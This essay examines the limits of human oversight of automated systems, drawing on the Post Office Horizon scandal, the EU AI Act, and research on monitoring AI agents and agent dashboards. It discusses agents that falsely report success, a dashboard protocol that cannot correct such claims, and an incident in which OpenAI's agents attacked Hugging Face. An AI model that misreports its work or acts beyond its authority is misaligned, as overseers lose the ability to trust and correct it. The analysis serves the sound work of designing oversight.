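The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report covers the human impact and compensation, and the rest is supposed to address responsibility. In July 2026, the inquiry's website still headlined the first volume. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gives September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest and calls even that very unlikely. It also reports that the police are waiting for the full report before they recommend charges. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal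 investigation* reports that the police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

Disputes about Capture, a floppy-disk program that post offices used before Horizon, were still reaching the courts. In March 2026 Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

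### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The rule originally referred to "mechanical instruments". IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) notes that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, took this term to include computers.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, and that it was working properly or that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice, just as Horizon was arriving in Post Office branches. The Commission had argued in 1997 that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from wrong data being entered. But Horizon's faults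 could be invisible to the user, and the resulting shortfall looked like the subpostmaster's mistake or theft.

Defendants could rebut the presumption, but they needed evidence of a fault. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs, so a subpostmaster who couldn't identify a fault had little chance of getting the records that might reveal one.

Section 69 might not have prevented the convictions. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords allowed a store detective with no expert knowledge of computers to testify that a shop's tills were working. A Post Office employee might have given similar evidence about Horizon. The Court of Appeal also quashed the convictions mainly because of poor investigation and disclosure, which would have been failures with or without section 69.

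### Attempts at reform

In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the rule, in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords to bring back section 69. In March she proposed a less demanding version, under which courts could accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it, and would otherwise have to be satisfied that it was reliable.

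Lord Arbuthnot supported Chakrabarti's proposal with examples from a letter the minister had sent him. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, while German systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output. But the minister seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew her proposal, as Parallel Parliament records. Arbuthnot said this would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how people could challenge a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it, a problem that would have remained under Chakrabarti's proposal.

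The main argument against a stricter rule is that it would be impractical, because so many criminal cases involve computer output. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every such case that the computer was working correctly. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* describes the changes as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, a much smaller step than removing the presumption.

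The draft changes concern Part 20 of the rules, on hearsay evidence. In June the committee made a separate set of amendments, the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October. These amendments don't change Part 20, and neither they nor the Victims and Courts Act 2026 removed the presumption.

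## What does human oversight need beyond the system's own display?

Subpostmasters could count the cash in their own branches, but they couldn't make the Post Office accept their count over Horizon's figure. A person overseeing an automated system may have the opposite problem, with full authority to overrule it but nothing to check its figures against. Laws and company policies often rely on this person to catch the system's mistakes, so it matters which ones they can catch.

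### Three premises

Human oversight means a person's ability to notice, understand and correct what an automated system does. The failures described so far support an argument about its limits:

1. An overseer can correct an error only if she can notice it.
2. She can notice it only if she has information that would be different without the error.
3. For some errors, a display that gets all its data from the system looks the same whether or not the error is there.

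It follows that an overseer who relies on such a display alone cannot correct those errors, however careful she is.

Bayes' rule makes the second premise precise:

- odds of an error after looking = odds before looking × (chance of seeing this if there is an error ÷ chance of seeing this if there isn't)

Suppose an agent reports that its website fixes are live, 10% of these reports are false, and the dashboard shows "Complete" every time. The fraction in brackets is then 1, so the odds that a report is false stay at 1 to 9 however long the overseer studies the dashboard. Suppose she also loads the page from another computer. This check fails for 80% of the fixes that aren't live and, because of network trouble, for 5% of those that are.

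| What the overseer sees | Calculation of the odds | Chance that the report is false |
|---|---|---|
| "Complete" on the dashboard | 1/9 × 1/1 | 10% |
| The page fails on another computer | 1/9 × 0.80/0.05 | 64% |
| The page works on another computer | 1/9 × 0.20/0.95 | 2% |

### Objections to the argument

People can protect themselves against errors they haven't noticed. A captain who stayed 20 miles away from every shoal would have kept the *Royal Majesty* afloat without knowing that its displayed position was 17 miles off, though the position would still have been wrong. The first premise therefore holds for correcting an error but not for limiting its harm. This precaution makes every voyage longer, and choosing a safe distance requires some idea of how large the error can get.

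Expertise seems to be an exception to the second premise, but it can help someone tell two situations apart only if the display differs between them. An experienced shop manager who sees ten days without a sale of a popular coffee will suspect an empty shelf, while a new manager may see only a quiet week. The experienced manager can do this because the sales figures changed. If an agent's report reads the same whether or not the fix is live, she can't tell from experience whether this report is false. She can learn how often such reports are false, and that may be reason enough to check.

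Experts can also observe things for themselves. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe people with type 1 diabetes whose insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically from glucose sensor readings. A user who feels shaky or sweaty has evidence of low blood sugar even if the sensor reading is normal. Air traffic controllers can compare a predicted flight path with the aircraft's position on radar. Both are good examples of effective oversight, and in both the overseer has a second source of evidence to check against the system's output. Gaube and colleagues warn, however, that automated insulin delivery may mask the symptoms, which would weaken the user's second source.

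The third premise covers only some errors, and many others remain visible. During the 2003 blackout, the regional coordinator's software couldn't reconcile its measurements with a wrong model of the grid, so staff knew that something was wrong. FaithDetector caught 87% of the known unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports, so agents' logs are useful to some extent. But that figure leaves out errors that left no trace in the logs, and nobody can tell from a system's records alone what share of its errors they reveal.

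An independent measurement may also cost more than the error. Leaving aside false alarms, a check is worth making if:

- chance of an error × chance that the check catches it in time × loss avoided > cost of the check

Using the website figures, if each fix that isn't live loses the company £500, a check is worth up to 10% × 80% × £500 = £40, and loading a page costs almost nothing. If the fix only corrects a spelling mistake and the loss is £5, the check is worth up to 40p. The company may reasonably skip it, but then it shouldn't count its overseer as a safeguard against that error.

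The hardest objection to answer is that automated checks may do the job better than people. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight can itself introduce mistakes and biases. On the *Royal Majesty*, an automatic comparison of GPS with Loran-C would have continued all night, while the officers never deliberately made one. This is a good reason to automate routine comparisons, but they still need a second source, because a program that reads only the system's own data has the same limitation as a person who does. People also still have to decide what to measure, judge whether an outcome is fair, act when the sources disagree, and test the automated check.

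### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including some of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. It divides its duties between providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Does it expressly require an independent source? |
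|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Mainly providers | A design that lets people monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | No |
| Article 15(4) | Providers | Measures against feedback loops in systems that continue to learn | No |
| Article 26 | Deployers | Competent, trained overseers with authority, and monitoring based on the provider's instructions | No |
| Article 72 | Providers | Collection and analysis of performance data throughout the system's life | No, but it allows for one |

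The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the system to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations and to remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to monitor it to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".

The text doesn't explicitly require an independent source, though that is a reasonable reading of it. If a malfunction never shows on the display, a provider that supplies nothing else hasn't enabled anyone to detect it. But "proportionate" gives a provider room to reply that a second source would cost too much.

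Article 14 also has a rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This comes closest to requiring independent confirmation, but the second person doesn't have to use a different source. In the flight-task experiments, working in pairs didn't reduce errors when both people relied on the same aid. The rule would be a better safeguard if both people compared the photographs themselves instead of reading the software's score.

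Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If a system continues to learn, its provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The requirement would apply to a model that keeps learning from patients whose care it has changed, but it may not apply to a lender's unchanging software, even though that software determines which borrowers' repayments the lender can observe.

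Under Article 26, deployers monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the instructions mention only the dashboard, a deployer could follow them without consulting another source. Article 72, as reproduced on euaiact.com, is more open, allowing monitoring data to come from deployers or "other sources". These could include a hospital's random audit, but the article doesn't require one.

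The Act's introductory recitals explain its purpose but aren't binding. One of them, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override. Such a constraint can limit the damage from an error that nobody sees, much like the captain's safe distance.

### When the duties apply

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the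 delay to unfinished technical standards and Commission guidelines.

The new dates cover Articles 14, 15 and 26. Article 72 is in a different chapter, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. This probably changes little before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check start on the later dates.

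The delay leaves time to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a dashboard, a stop button and a trained overseer. In an experiment, testers could plant 20 errors, 16 of which change the display. An overseer who catches 15 of those 16 and none of the other four has a detection rate of 75%. Better training could raise this to 80% at most, and any further improvement would require another source of information.

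### A framework for designing oversight

Gaube and colleagues' framework breaks oversight into parts that an organisation can check. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, and a suitable action must be feasible in the situation. The argument above concerns whether the information is available, while most research on automation bias concerns what people do with information they already have.

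The framework also separates three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects one scan, a technical team looks for a decline in accuracy across many scans, and a compliance officer may order the model retrained based on patients' reports. An error nobody could recognise in one case may be obvious across a thousand, unless the same distortion affects all of them.

An organisation can document each layer by filling in a template, which Gaube and colleagues tried on four uses of AI. For software that scores recorded job interviews, filling it in showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The example also shows how hard it is to recognise an independent source. The hiring manager gets a warning tool that monitors the error rate of the software's transcripts. Measuring that rate requires a correct transcript, so a person has to listen to some interviews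 and type out what the applicants said. If the software estimates the rate from its own confidence scores instead, there will be no warning about an accent that it transcribes wrongly with high confidence.

The outcomes listed for the same example include the later job performance of the people hired. This measure has the selective labels problem, because the company never sees how well the rejected applicants would have worked. Gaube and colleagues include comparisons with "valid external benchmarks" among the useful signs of trouble, but their framework doesn't require them, so an organisation could fill in the whole template and still rely on the system's own data.

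### Overseers who get worse at the job

A good source of information is of little use if the person overseeing the system has stopped looking at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than a person can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. After many harmless requests, users approve the next one with little thought. They also do less of the work themselves, so they gradually lose the skill needed to recognise a bad result.

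Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training could make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which leads to more hasty approvals. The overseer's behaviour then helps shape her own display. They present this feedback loop as a possibility in a position paper and don't test it from start to finish. There is some evidence for the separate steps, such as the decline in unassisted examinations at Polish endoscopy centres, but that study didn't involve agents.

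Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as one step in a long plan. That explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it better. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they argue that no interface can make up for long hours or for an employer who rewards fast approvals.

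Many proposed remedies protect overseers' attention by having them take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, regularly work without AI, and write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. An employer can also test overseers by planting known errors in the agent's output, and an auditor can check the agent's summary against the raw log.

Employers could also track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluations. If employers set a target for review time, reviewers could easily meet it by leaving the window open.

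### What an agent dashboard can show

A person who oversees dozens of agents can't read all their logs and needs a dashboard. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a common format for the data that such dashboards use. Each agent reports its state to a server, which passes it on to dashboards. The proposal is a first draft, and nobody has validated it independently yet.

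The draft deals well with agents that stop reporting. Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat, and if the server receives nothing for two and a half of those intervals, it marks the agent "unreachable". In one example, the server marks an agent with a ten-second interval unreachable 25 seconds after its last report. The agent's last known task stays on the screen with a "stale" label. The control room in Ohio had no such label when its charts went flat. But the draft only recommends marking old task data as stale.

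A separate, optional check looks for agents that keep sending heartbeats but make no progress. The agent increases a counter after each step, such as a call to a language model, and the server marks the agent "stalled" if the counter stops for too long. This would catch a frozen program but would probably miss an agent that keeps repeating the same useless step, because every repetition increases the counter.

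Gosmar and colleagues also want dashboards to include observations from outside the agent. If an agent reports that it is healthy but other programs repeatedly get no response from it, the server keeps both reports and the dashboard should highlight the disagreement. Keeping both is better than replacing one with the other, since the other programs could be wrong too.

The rules for completed tasks are weaker. Suppose the agent that repaired the website reports its task as "completed", and ten minutes later a check from another computer shows that the old version is still running. In the draft, "completed" is a final state, and the server rejects any attempt to change it. The overseer could open a new task or flag the agent as unhealthy, but the original entry would stay "completed" until it disappeared from the live view. The draft has rules for when outside observers can override an agent's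 report about whether it is running or under restriction, but none for a false claim of success. This gap is serious because false claims of success are common in the studies of agents' reports.

The dashboard also leaves out the content of the agents' work, to protect confidential data. That is sensible, but it means an overseer needs another way to see the evidence behind a claim.

### Information, time and authority

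An overseer needs at least one source of information that would change if an error were present, and it has to reach her in time. Suppose she is responsible for 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. If an independent check takes ten minutes, she can check at most 48 decisions a day, or 12%. Being more careful would not raise that number, but the employer can hire more people, automate the check, or have her audit a random sample and accept that most decisions go out unchecked.

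The check also has to finish in time to prevent or limit the harm. A failed website repair costs more with each hour, so a check after five minutes is still useful, but a check on deleting a customer database has to happen before the agent acts. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that agents should stop for approval before actions with serious consequences, and work within fixed limits the rest of the time so that approval requests stay rare.

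In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and warn that having an operator present doesn't prove there is human oversight. When agents delegate work to each other, events move faster, which can leave the operator less time to step in. The review didn't assess whether operators can supervise such systems, because that would require experiments with people and a system stable enough to compare them against.

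Authority means that the overseer can stop or reverse a decision without first having to persuade anyone. Gaube and colleagues also include her skill and her willingness to act, which depends on the consequences she faces for acting. If she has to justify every delay but never an approval, she will learn to approve. Mitchell and colleagues add that she shouldn't benefit when the work is approved.

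The overseer's instruction also has to take effect, and the display may not show whether it has. Under Gosmar and colleagues' draft, an operator can mark an agent as "quarantined", and the agent can't remove the label. But other programs have to isolate the agent, for instance by no longer sending it work. If one of them fails, the dashboard still shows "quarantined". Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the label shows only what was commanded, so the overseer needs a separate way to confirm that the agent has stopped.

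### Complaints and appeals

People outside the organisation are sometimes the first to report what a system has done. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage give these dates for the attack on Hugging Face:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

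OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. The dates alone don't explain the delay.

Ordinary users and customers can supply the same kind of outside information by complaining. Complaints are easy to collect, but they don't measure how often a system is wrong. In the earlier lending example, the software refused 400 applicants, of whom 300 would have repaid. Suppose 10% of those 300 appeal, and 4% of the other 100. The lender receives 34 appeals, and 30 of them deserve to succeed. Wrong refusals therefore make up 88% of the appeals but 75% of all refusals, and 270 applicants who would have repaid never appeal. The lender also doesn't hear from the 30 people it wrongly approved, who have no reason to complain about getting a loan. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence, since people may not know that software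 made the decision or that they can object.

An appeal adds information only if the reviewer looks at something new. A reviewer who sees the same score from the same software will usually reach the same result, but might reach a different one after asking for recent bank statements. Somebody also has to read the complaints together, since a subpostmaster who phoned the helpline couldn't see that others had the same problem. No system should be able to close complaints about its own work based on its own reports, as happened in the example of the two website agents.

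The AI Act provides for some of this. As adopted in 2024, Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authority that enforces the Act. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them. Neither article gives them a right to a new decision, but an explanation can expose an error that the overseer couldn't have seen. If a lender explains that it refused an applicant because of her low income, she knows whether the income on file is correct.
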